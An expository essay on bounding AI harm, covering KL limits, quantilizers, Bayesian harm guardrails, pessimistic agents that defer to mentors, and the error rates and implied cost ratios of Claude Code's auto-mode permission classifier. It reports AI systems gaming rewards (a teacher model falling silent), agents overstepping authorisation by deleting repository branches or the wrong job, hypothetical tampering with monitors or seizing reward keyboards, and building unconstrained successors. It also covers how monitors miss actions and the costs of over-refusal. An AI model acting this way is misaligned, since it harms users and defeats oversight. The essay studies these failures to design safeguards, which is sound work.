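Developers often keep a language model near its base distribution during training by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, so it can stay small even when the ratio for one output becomes huge.

Suppose the base model produces a certain output once in a billion times, while the trained model produces it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base. The divergence is about 0.15. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have a q of about 0.86 and could multiply any cost by at most 1.16, whereas the trained model has made one output ten million times as probable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its guarantee on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself and would be about 100,000 here.

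*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this weakness matters if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are not very rare. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value.

Kwa and colleagues also study a system that picks at random among outputs above some score, which amounts to a quantilizer. If the errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to the true value, the average true value of its picks falls back to the base distribution's average as the cutoff rises. A very small q would then bring no benefit, and the bound on its cost would be very weak. The scoring models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, but they warn that future models may not be.

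### Trusting a learned base distribution

Trusting the base distribution means different things depending on whether the action or the situation is new. If a robot considers a strange action in an ordinary kitchen, people's past behaviour shows that the action is rare, and the cap keeps it rare. If the kitchen is unlike any other, there is no record of what people do there, so a model has to predict it. The bound then applies to the prediction, not to what people would really do.

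In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse an ideal learner that predicts human actions by weighing every hypothesis a computer could express. In an unprecedented situation, it can't rule out that people will suddenly start to follow a simple new rule, such as doing whatever maximises the reward. They prove that a system can therefore switch to getting nearly maximal reward with only a small total KL divergence from the learner's predictions, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

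The theorem is about KL limits, but the same problem affects quantilizers. If the learner assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to people disabling a safety device, a 0.001-quantilizer may disable it every time.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played both a teacher and a student, and the teacher was rewarded when the student's replies were positive. With a total KL limit of 20 for the conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher in 88.7% of comparisons. With a limit of 10, the teacher was still often silent. That limit corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the team doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have such a teacher.

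The proposed remedy is an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of people assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. If one of those models is correct, the imitator never overestimates how often people take an action, so a limit relative to the learned distribution is also a limit relative to real people. Nobody has a practical version of this imitator yet.

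*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to several existing models, some of which may be unsafe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. If three models give an output probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%, and s is 2, the algorithm accepts it only about 3% of the time. After R rejected outputs, it gives no answer.

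The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, whatever counts as unsafe. This bound is similar to Taylor's, but it requires us to trust some of the models, though we don't need to know which ones. The algorithm often gives no answer if the safe models rarely agree. Kalai and colleagues also note that the bound applies to one request at a time, so leaks of secret information can add up over many requests.

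A developer who can measure a particular harm doesn't have to guard against every cost function. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe system and a more ambitious one, and caps how much more probable the ambitious one can make any action than the safe one does. The method uses records of the safe system's actions and the harm each one did. It reweights these records to estimate the harm at each cap, allowing for the next action being as bad as possible. It raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit.

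In a simulated task modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled system's proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept this share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the best design found, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee holds on average over many cases and assumes that the kinds of situation the system meets don't change. Prinster and colleagues say that if they do, the developer may have to set the cap again with new data.

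## A harm guardrail and a deferring agent: acting on the worst plausible theory

Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator uses whichever plausible model of people gives an action the lowest probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same caution directly to harm. It describes a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high. Nobody knows the true risk, so the guardrail uses the highest risk that any plausible theory of the world predicts.

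They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The others may outvote that member, but if the committee accepts the most alarming prediction instead of voting, its estimate will be at least as high as the correct member's.

### Which theories count as plausible

A theory here is anything that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' theorem updates as data arrive. The guardrail considers the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then rejects an action if any kept theory gives that action a probability of harm above a limit C.

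Suppose the file program is deciding whether to delete a folder called "old", and it has three theories about the user. The first, with probability 90%, is that the user keeps only leftover copies there, in which case deletion has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. The second, with probability 8%, is that the folder contains drafts the user rarely opens, and the chance of harm is 1%. The third, with probability 2%, is that the user moves unfinished work there, and the chance of harm is 60%. The limit C is 5%.

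| α | Theories kept | Highest harm probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 0.1% | Delete |
| 0.05 | First and second | 1% | Delete |
| 0.01 | All three | 60% | Keep the folder |

The average harm probability, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 1.37%. With α at 0.05, the guardrail's estimate is below this average because it excludes the one theory that predicts a high probability of harm. Taking the worst case is therefore cautious only if α is small enough.

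### What the guarantee requires

Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the harm probability of any action, however long it runs. Every action it permits then has a true harm probability of at most C.

The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data, so the data rarely count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. Then the true theory always stays on the list, and the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

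The guarantee allows the data to change over time. It doesn't require a written definition of harm, and the theories can disagree about what harm is. For example, as long as a monitoring system works, the data can't distinguish the theory that harm is what actually happens from the theory that harm is what the monitor records. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the first theory treats tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can then reject even the first attempt to tamper.

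However, the true theory must be among those the system considers, and the developer doesn't know its prior probability, so nobody can check that α is small enough. The guardrail must also calculate the theories' probabilities exactly, but in practice a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes, as language models learned to exploit faulty verifiers.

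When observations are independent and come from a fixed source, a simpler version uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, that theory's harm prediction is at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations required.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each of ten machines had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features raised the average payout. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. If a payout exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable machines were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 turns and also ended if the guardrail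 rejected every machine. The team ran 10,000 episodes for various values of C and α.

With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. The extra risk initially increased reward, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so deaths and reward were both low. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average harm probability, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The version for independent observations was about as strict as the guardrail with a very low α, although its assumptions didn't hold here.

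One guardrail, included for comparison, used the true harm probabilities. It had almost no deaths at low limits, but many at a limit of C = 0.1. A 10% risk on every turn adds up to a 93% chance of death over 25 turns. To keep the total risk below 5%, the limit would have to be about 0.2% per turn.

Even in this small world, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, because the true list has a prior of 1/1,024. At higher values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer machines. When a machine's true harm probability was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. These errors mattered most, and a developer who counted overestimates across all actions would have missed them.

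### The limit as a cost ratio

The limit C is the threshold rule stated in terms of harm. If h is the probability that an action is harmful, the probability p that it is harmless is 1 − h. The threshold rule permits the action when p ≥ C_FI / (C_FI + C_FE), which is the same as

h ≤ C_FE / (C_FI + C_FE).

A developer who sets C therefore implicitly chooses a cost ratio of (1 − C)/C. With a limit of 10%, permitting a harmful action counts as 9 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. At 1% the ratio is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. In the bandit, an agent that dies on the second turn loses up to 23 turns of reward, while one that rejects a machine usually loses only the difference in reward between that machine and the next best. A ratio of 9 is probably too low for early turns, which may be why C = 0.1 did badly.

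Using the worst theory adds caution beyond the 5% limit, which already implies a cost ratio of 19. If the three theories about the folder have the right probabilities, deleting it has an expected cost of 0.0137 × 19, or 0.26, compared with 0.99 for keeping it. The strict guardrail keeps it anyway. This makes sense only if the developer distrusts the theories' probabilities, because the average is reliable only if they are all right, while the worst case is reliable as long as the true theory is on the list.

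A single limit also treats all harms as equally bad, because in this model harm either happens or doesn't. Suppose a needless refusal wastes one minute of the user's time, losing a shopping list wastes ten, and losing the only copy of a tax return wastes 10,000. The right limits are then 9.1% for the list and 0.01% for the tax return. A limit of 1% is about nine times too strict for the list and 100 times too lax for the tax return.

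*SAGE* (2026), a design for a guardrail on generative AI, uses five levels of severity, from benign to imminent severe harm, and five responses, from a normal answer to starting an incident process. Each combination of level and response has its own loss, and the system considers a set of plausible probabilities for the levels. The design therefore needs no single limit, but someone has to set the loss for every combination.

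### Comparing harm with the harm of refusing

The 2024 guardrail does not account for harm caused by refusing an action. Suppose a proposed action has a 2% chance of ending in disaster, while doing nothing has a 10% chance. A guardrail with a 1% limit rejects the action, although doing nothing is five times as likely to end in disaster. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a guardrail that blocks every unsafe output can still create risk through what it leaves out. It also proves that for some precisely defined policies, no program can both block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one.

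Bengio has since developed the guardrail as part of a larger design called Scientist AI, a system that predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the guardrail can block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues compare the predicted harm from giving an answer with that from withholding it. If answering raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, the system gives no prediction and can switch to a safe fallback.

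This handles the example above, since acting lowers the odds of disaster. But log-odds don't measure expected cost. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 increases the log-odds by about as much as raising it from 1% to 50%, yet the second increase adds thousands of times more expected cost. The threshold rule instead permits the action if it raises the probability of disaster by at most V/D, where D is the cost of a disaster and V is the value lost by refusing.

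The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different risk, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Under the theorem's assumptions this is very unlikely, because the understatements would have to be consistent with each other across many questions, and nothing in training rewards them. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes that come from too little data, which are the kind most likely in a novel case.

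### When the probabilities move and the threshold stays

A limit derived from costs works only as long as the harm probabilities are accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a common kind of training can change them. The language model in the study predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a small cube past an object it shouldn't touch. Of twelve possible outcomes, nine were hazards, such as hitting the object or dropping the cube. The team could calculate the true probabilities by running every combination of friction, delay and position error. On new layouts, the model's hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

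They then trained it further on comparisons. A judge saw two descriptions and chose the one closer to what had happened, and the Bradley–Terry method, which is widely used to learn from preferences, raised the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The judge was always honest, but a description can win by being closer to the truth than its rival without ever coming true.

For a simpler case, suppose a cube ends up on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half. When it ends up on the right, "middle" beats "left", and when it ends up on the left, "middle" beats "right". Each of the three descriptions therefore wins half its comparisons against each of the others. The Bradley–Terry method gives them all the same probability, so the model assigns a probability of one third to "middle", which never happens.

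In the robot experiment, the training moved about 40% of the probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation, many of them hazards. In one example, the true hazard probability was 20.0%, and the trained model's estimate was 36.7%.

The team had chosen a threshold of 0.23 for the original model, counting a hazard as three times as bad as a successful push was good. If every push ended in either success or a hazard, the threshold rule would give 0.25. The table compares the original model with two training runs for each method, one of which used the judge's rule to work out what the comparisons implied about the true outcome. A false reject is a false exclusion, and a false allow is a false inclusion. The value is per decision, on a scale where a successful push is worth 100.

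| Model | False rejects | False allows | Value at the old threshold | New threshold | Value at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before comparisons | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.2 | 0.23 | 13.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | 12.8% and 13.2% | 0% and 0% | 10.3 and 10.3 | 0.46 and 0.42 | 13.4 and 13.1 |
| Training that uses the judge's rule | 1.7% and 1.5% | 4.0% and 3.1% | 13.4 and 13.4 | 0.18 and 0.22 | 12.7 and 13.3 |

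With the old threshold, the robot refused many safe pushes. A new threshold fixed this, because the model still ranked situations by risk about as well as before. But choosing that threshold required true outcome data, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

The inflated probabilities can help by accident. When a hazard was weighted nine times as heavily as a success, the Bradley–Terry model did 5 to 6 points better than the one that used the judge's rule, although both did worse than the original. The loss at the lower ratio depended largely on four physically impossible outcomes, all counted as hazards. Without them, it averaged 0.6 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether such training can also make a model underestimate hazards, which would be more dangerous for a guardrail.

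### A pessimist with a mentor

A guardrail that rejects every action leaves the system with nothing to do, as in the bandit. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already studied an agent that defers to a mentor instead. The mentor may be a person or a program that people know to be safe.

This agent learns from rewards. It ranks its theories of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It calculates each plan's expected reward under whichever of these theories is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward. To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, it samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get.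 If this estimate exceeds the chosen plan's worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

Pessimism leads to deference because the data cannot refute some pessimistic theories. For any event that has never happened, such as the robot mixing bleach with another cleaner, there is a theory that matches the true one on everything so far but predicts zero reward forever after the event. If the agent's top theories include this one, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

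Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it hands over to the mentor on any given step falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has described that event to it. So if the mentor never causes the event, it probably never happens. For this to hold, the event must be simple enough for the agent's theories to detect, and the true theory must again be on the list.

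The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, heads always earns twice as much as tails, but the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Pessimism can also guide an agent that is unsure of its goal. The agent might not know whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that keeps both theories expects that seizing the keyboard would leave the operators unsatisfied, so the plan has a low worst-case value.

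### The price in delay

The chance that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true theory and c is the probability of the theory with the disaster divided by that of the true theory. Suppose w is 0.1 and the disaster takes 20 extra bits to describe, so c is about one in a million under a simplicity prior. To keep the chance below 1%, the agent must consider theories that together cover all but about a billionth of its belief.

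With so many theories to consider, the agent needs a lot of experience before its worst case looks better than the mentor's performance. In an online summary, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. The theorems don't limit the delay, and the calculations are far too large for any real computer.

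*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design with a measurable delay. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent assigns some probability to a reward of −L, where L is large. After a run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands over control whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below.

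L works like a cost ratio. If the agent expects the maximum reward without a disaster, and a reward of −L forever if there is one, it hands over control when the probability of disaster reaches 2/(L + 1). When L is 999, that threshold is 0.2%.

The expected number of these handovers is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where the discount factor γ determines how much the agent values future rewards. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and w at one in 1,000, the limit is about 690,000. The real number may be much lower, but each additional bit in the description of a disaster doubles the L needed for the guarantee, and so doubles this limit.

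The guarantee that the agent won't cause a disaster also rules out any achievement that is simple to describe but beyond all its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over might be unable to stop that successor.

### Learners that know what they know

Cohen and Hutter's agent weighs rewards to decide when to defer. A learner can instead ask whenever its remaining theories disagree, an approach Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008 as "knows what it knows" learning. For each case, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", and if it says "I don't know", it is shown the right answer. It may do this only a limited number of times and, apart from a small chance of failure, must never give a wrong answer.

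The method is easy when the learner has a finite list of rules, one of which is true. The learner answers if all the rules that fit the data agree, and otherwise asks. In Yudkowsky's number example, which has four rules, it asks about 21 because 21 fits "odd numbers" but not the other three. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner never needs more than three questions.

Unlike a heavy penalty, this method needs no cost ratio or probabilities. In effect, it treats every error as infinitely costly, so it can require many questions. Suppose a machine has 1,000 buttons and exactly one causes a disaster. A learner that assumes each new button is safe makes at most one error, but that error is the disaster. To rule out any error, the learner can need 999 questions.

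### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Real systems rarely have a short list of rules that is sure to contain the true one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with a measure of similarity. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. It tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all the steps without catastrophe.

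Their first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. The agent can't ask in most of them, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

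The positive result assumes that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's behaviour if mistakes were harmless, and that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The agent follows such an algorithm, but asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The algorithm makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

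Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to heaven and the other to hell. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot know in advance which is which, but a mentor can tell it. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often.

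The distance check, like Turner's volume penalty, depends on the choice of features, so an agent that measures the wrong ones won't ask about a poisoned burrito. Plaut and colleagues assume only that some suitable set of features exists. Their algorithm doesn't require an interpretation of the features, but it does have to measure distances in them.

### A known price for an unknown one

These designs all ask a question instead of risking an error. Nobody may know how bad the error would be, but the burden of a question is fairly predictable. Suppose a question takes one minute of someone's time, a needless refusal wastes 20 minutes and a harmful action is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. If the answers are always right, the system should act when the probability of harm is below 0.1%, refuse when it is above 95%, and ask in between. Without the option to ask, it should act below about 2%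 and refuse otherwise. The same reasoning applies to a language model that can act, refuse or escalate to a person.

The advantage is greatest when the severity of the harm is hard to estimate. At a 1% risk, asking is better than acting whenever the harm would be worse than losing 100 minutes, so nobody has to decide whether it would be as bad as losing a thousand minutes or a million. But the severity still determines when the system can stop asking. If the harm would be as bad as losing a million minutes, the system should act on its own only at risks below one in a million.

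The expected loss from asking is also predictable only if the mentor is reliable, because otherwise it depends on the unknown size of the harm. Suppose the mentor overlooks one dangerous action in ten. At a risk of 1%, the expected loss from asking is then one minute plus a thousandth of the loss from the harm. If the harm is equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes, the total is 2 minutes, and asking is still the best choice. If the harm is equivalent to losing a million minutes, the total is 1,001 minutes, and refusing outright is much better, at about 20 minutes.

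The kind of help the system asks for therefore matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. So their agent lets the mentor choose the action, as do the agents of Ebtekar and Plaut. An approval request, which the coding agent Claude Code can fall back on, is harder to answer safely because the person has to judge a plan they didn't make. Letting the mentor choose works less well if the system is attempting something that no mentor knows how to do.

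Sometimes nobody is available to answer. A self-driving car can't wait for advice in the middle of a junction, and stopping there may be unsafe, so it needs a fallback that is safe without help. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. For office tasks, giving up often does little harm. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that letting language model agents quit risky or ambiguous tasks made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful, although it tested them on just one benchmark. It calls quitting a coarse mechanism, since a clarifying question might have let the agent finish the task.

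A system may also ask too often. In the 2024 theorem, the upper limit on the number of questions depends on how many features describe a situation. Over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this limit rises from about 100,000 questions with one feature to about 720,000 with ten. The limit on how far the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe can fall below the mentor's also rises, from about 0.01 to about 0.5. These are worst cases, but real situations have many more than ten features. A person who has to answer hundreds of questions a day may also start approving requests without reading them, so the mentor's error rate can depend on how often the system asks.

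## The permission classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model reviews Claude Code's actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August, except for users who had already chosen another mode.

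The reviewing model is a permission classifier that Anthropic tuned to catch honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy, and overeager actions, where the agent understands what the user wants but does more than the user would approve. In one internal incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes overeagerness as a failure of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage the user never agreed to.

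### Which actions the classifier reviews

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows specific commands that the user has approved in advance and actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

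The classifier begins with a quick filter. The model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Actions that the filter allows run without further review. If the filter blocks an action, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and after this slower review it decides whether to keep the block.

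The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic left these out to prevent the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and found that including them made the classifier worse on overeager actions. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

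### What counts as permission

An overeager action usually helps with the user's task, so its helpfulness is not evidence that the user authorised it. The classifier is therefore instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user had authorised cancelling a job, but the agent chose which one, and it could have belonged to someone else.

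Like Yudkowsky's conservative concept, this default doesn't depend on a complete list of dangers, though the classifier also uses a list. It had more than twenty block rules in March, and by November Anthropic's documentation described about 45 kinds of action that it blocks by default. Some are broad, such as deleting any stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

Permission matters mostly after an action has matched one of these rules, which Anthropic's configuration guide divides into soft and hard. A listed exception overrides a soft rule, as does a message in which the user specifically describes the action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier blocks the next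 force push unless the user has given standing permission. Nothing overrides a hard rule while auto mode is on.

### Error rates

Anthropic treats "block" as the positive answer, so a false positive is a false exclusion and a false negative is a false inclusion. It measured false exclusions on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and false inclusions on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

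| Version | False exclusions among ordinary actions | False inclusions among overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full pipeline (filter and review) | 0.4% | 17% |

The review removes about 95% of the false exclusions, but it raises the share of overeager actions that get through from about one in 15 to one in six.

A sample of 52 cases is too small to support firm conclusions. A rate of 17% corresponds to nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, and Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. The two versions differ by only five or six actions. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

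In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change without mentioning a force push, or had approved a similar action once before.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote to make permission hard to judge. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. Each had a clear aim, but they varied in how precisely they named their targets, how many things the action could affect and how much was at stake. For each request, the team specified which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent then worked in a simulated environment, and a language model judged the resulting 253 actions. The model agreed with human annotators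 on 44 of a sample of 50 actions.

Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It therefore blocked about 30% of each group, so on this test a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Making the classifier more cautious would help only if it then blocked unauthorised actions at a higher rate than safe ones.

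Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side far more often than ordinary work does. They also tested only one agent model, with the classifier as it was in April 2026. One of their exploratory results suggests that the classifier responds to the stakes. In high-risk environments it blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones, and let through 74.7% of unauthorised actions, compared with 88.1%. Under the threshold rule, the classifier should shift in this direction when false inclusions do more harm.

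### The cost ratio implied by the full pipeline

Anthropic hasn't published a cost for either error, but its error rates show which cost ratios would justify the full pipeline. The calculation below is a reconstruction, not Anthropic's stated reasoning.

Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, so 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. The filter alone would block about 8,490 harmless actions and miss 6.6 dangerous ones. The full pipeline would block about 400 harmless actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. The review therefore prevents about 8,090 false exclusions but adds 10.4 false inclusions, which is about 780 prevented for each one added. It is worthwhile only if a false inclusion does less harm than 780 false exclusions.

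In general, if d is the share of actions that are dangerous, the full pipeline is better than the filter alone when

C_FI / C_FE < (0.085 − 0.004) / (0.17 − 0.066) × (1 − d)/d ≈ 0.78 × (1 − d)/d.

The cost ratio also has a lower limit, below which it would be better to have no classifier. At one dangerous action in 1,000, the full pipeline stops 83 dangerous actions for 400 false exclusions, so it is better than no classifier if a false inclusion costs more than about five false exclusions. Among these three options, the full pipeline is therefore the best for any cost ratio between about 5 and 780. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the range is about 48 to 7,800.

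The upper limit is close to the ratio of harmless to dangerous actions because the review releases similar shares of each. It lifts the filter's block on 8.1% of all harmless actions and 10.4% of all dangerous ones, so the odds that a released action is dangerous are only about 1.3 times the odds for an average action. But the estimated limit of 780 depends on the five or six overeager actions that separate the two versions. If there were five, the 95% interval for the share of dangerous actions released runs from about 3% to 21%, and the limit could be anywhere from roughly 400 to 2,500.

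The share of dangerous actions is even less certain. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models were irreversible. If 0.8% of the actions that reach the classifier were dangerous, the upper limit would be about 97. The dangerous share could be smaller, and the limit higher, because most irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are probably authorised. But the share could also be larger, because the classifier reviews only the riskier part of an agent's work. Benchmarks don't provide a reliable estimate either. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour on 19.51% of its harmless tasks, but it builds its scenarios to provoke such behaviour.

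If a false exclusion wastes half a minute, the limits of 780 and 7,800 false exclusions come to 6.5 and 65 hours. The full pipeline is the better choice only if a false inclusion wastes less time than that on average, and a few disasters can dominate the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 false inclusions waste one hour each and the other wastes 1,000 hours. The average is then about 11 hours, so the full pipeline is better if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, but the filter alone is better if one in 1,000 is.

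Anthropic says it tried to reduce the misses by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm. That judgment requires some view of how many false exclusions are as bad as one false inclusion, even if nobody wrote down a number.

### How the design changes the costs

The calculation treats the harm from each of the two errors as fixed, but it depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, the agent receives a reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way, then carries on. A false exclusion therefore usually leads to one retry. If every block ended the session instead, even a false exclusion rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem, because a session with 500 harmless actions under review would have about an 87% chance of at least one false exclusion.

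Sometimes a retry also supplies the missing information. The classifier blocks a command to delete a folder's contents if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value isn't in the conversation. The agent can then repeat the command with the folder's actual name, which the classifier can check. Claude Code also looks for uncommitted work before a command that might discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. Both steps reduce the uncertainty with much less trouble than an error would probably cause.

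After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user to approve the action. How much harm a false exclusion does therefore depends on how many blocks came before it. The filter alone would reach 20 false exclusions after about 235 harmless actions, while the full pipeline would take about 5,000. With only the filter, users in long sessions would keep getting the approval requests that auto mode replaces, which is another reason for the review.

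These averages assume that false exclusions are spread evenly, but they often come in clusters. For example, the classifier may repeatedly block an internal server that isn't on its list of trusted destinations, until a user adds it. Claude Code used to end the run at these limits when nobody was available to approve an action. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now skips the blocked action and keeps working.

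How often the classifier blocks actions doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false exclusion rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviewed 26 actions, all harmless, would still have a 10% chance of a block.

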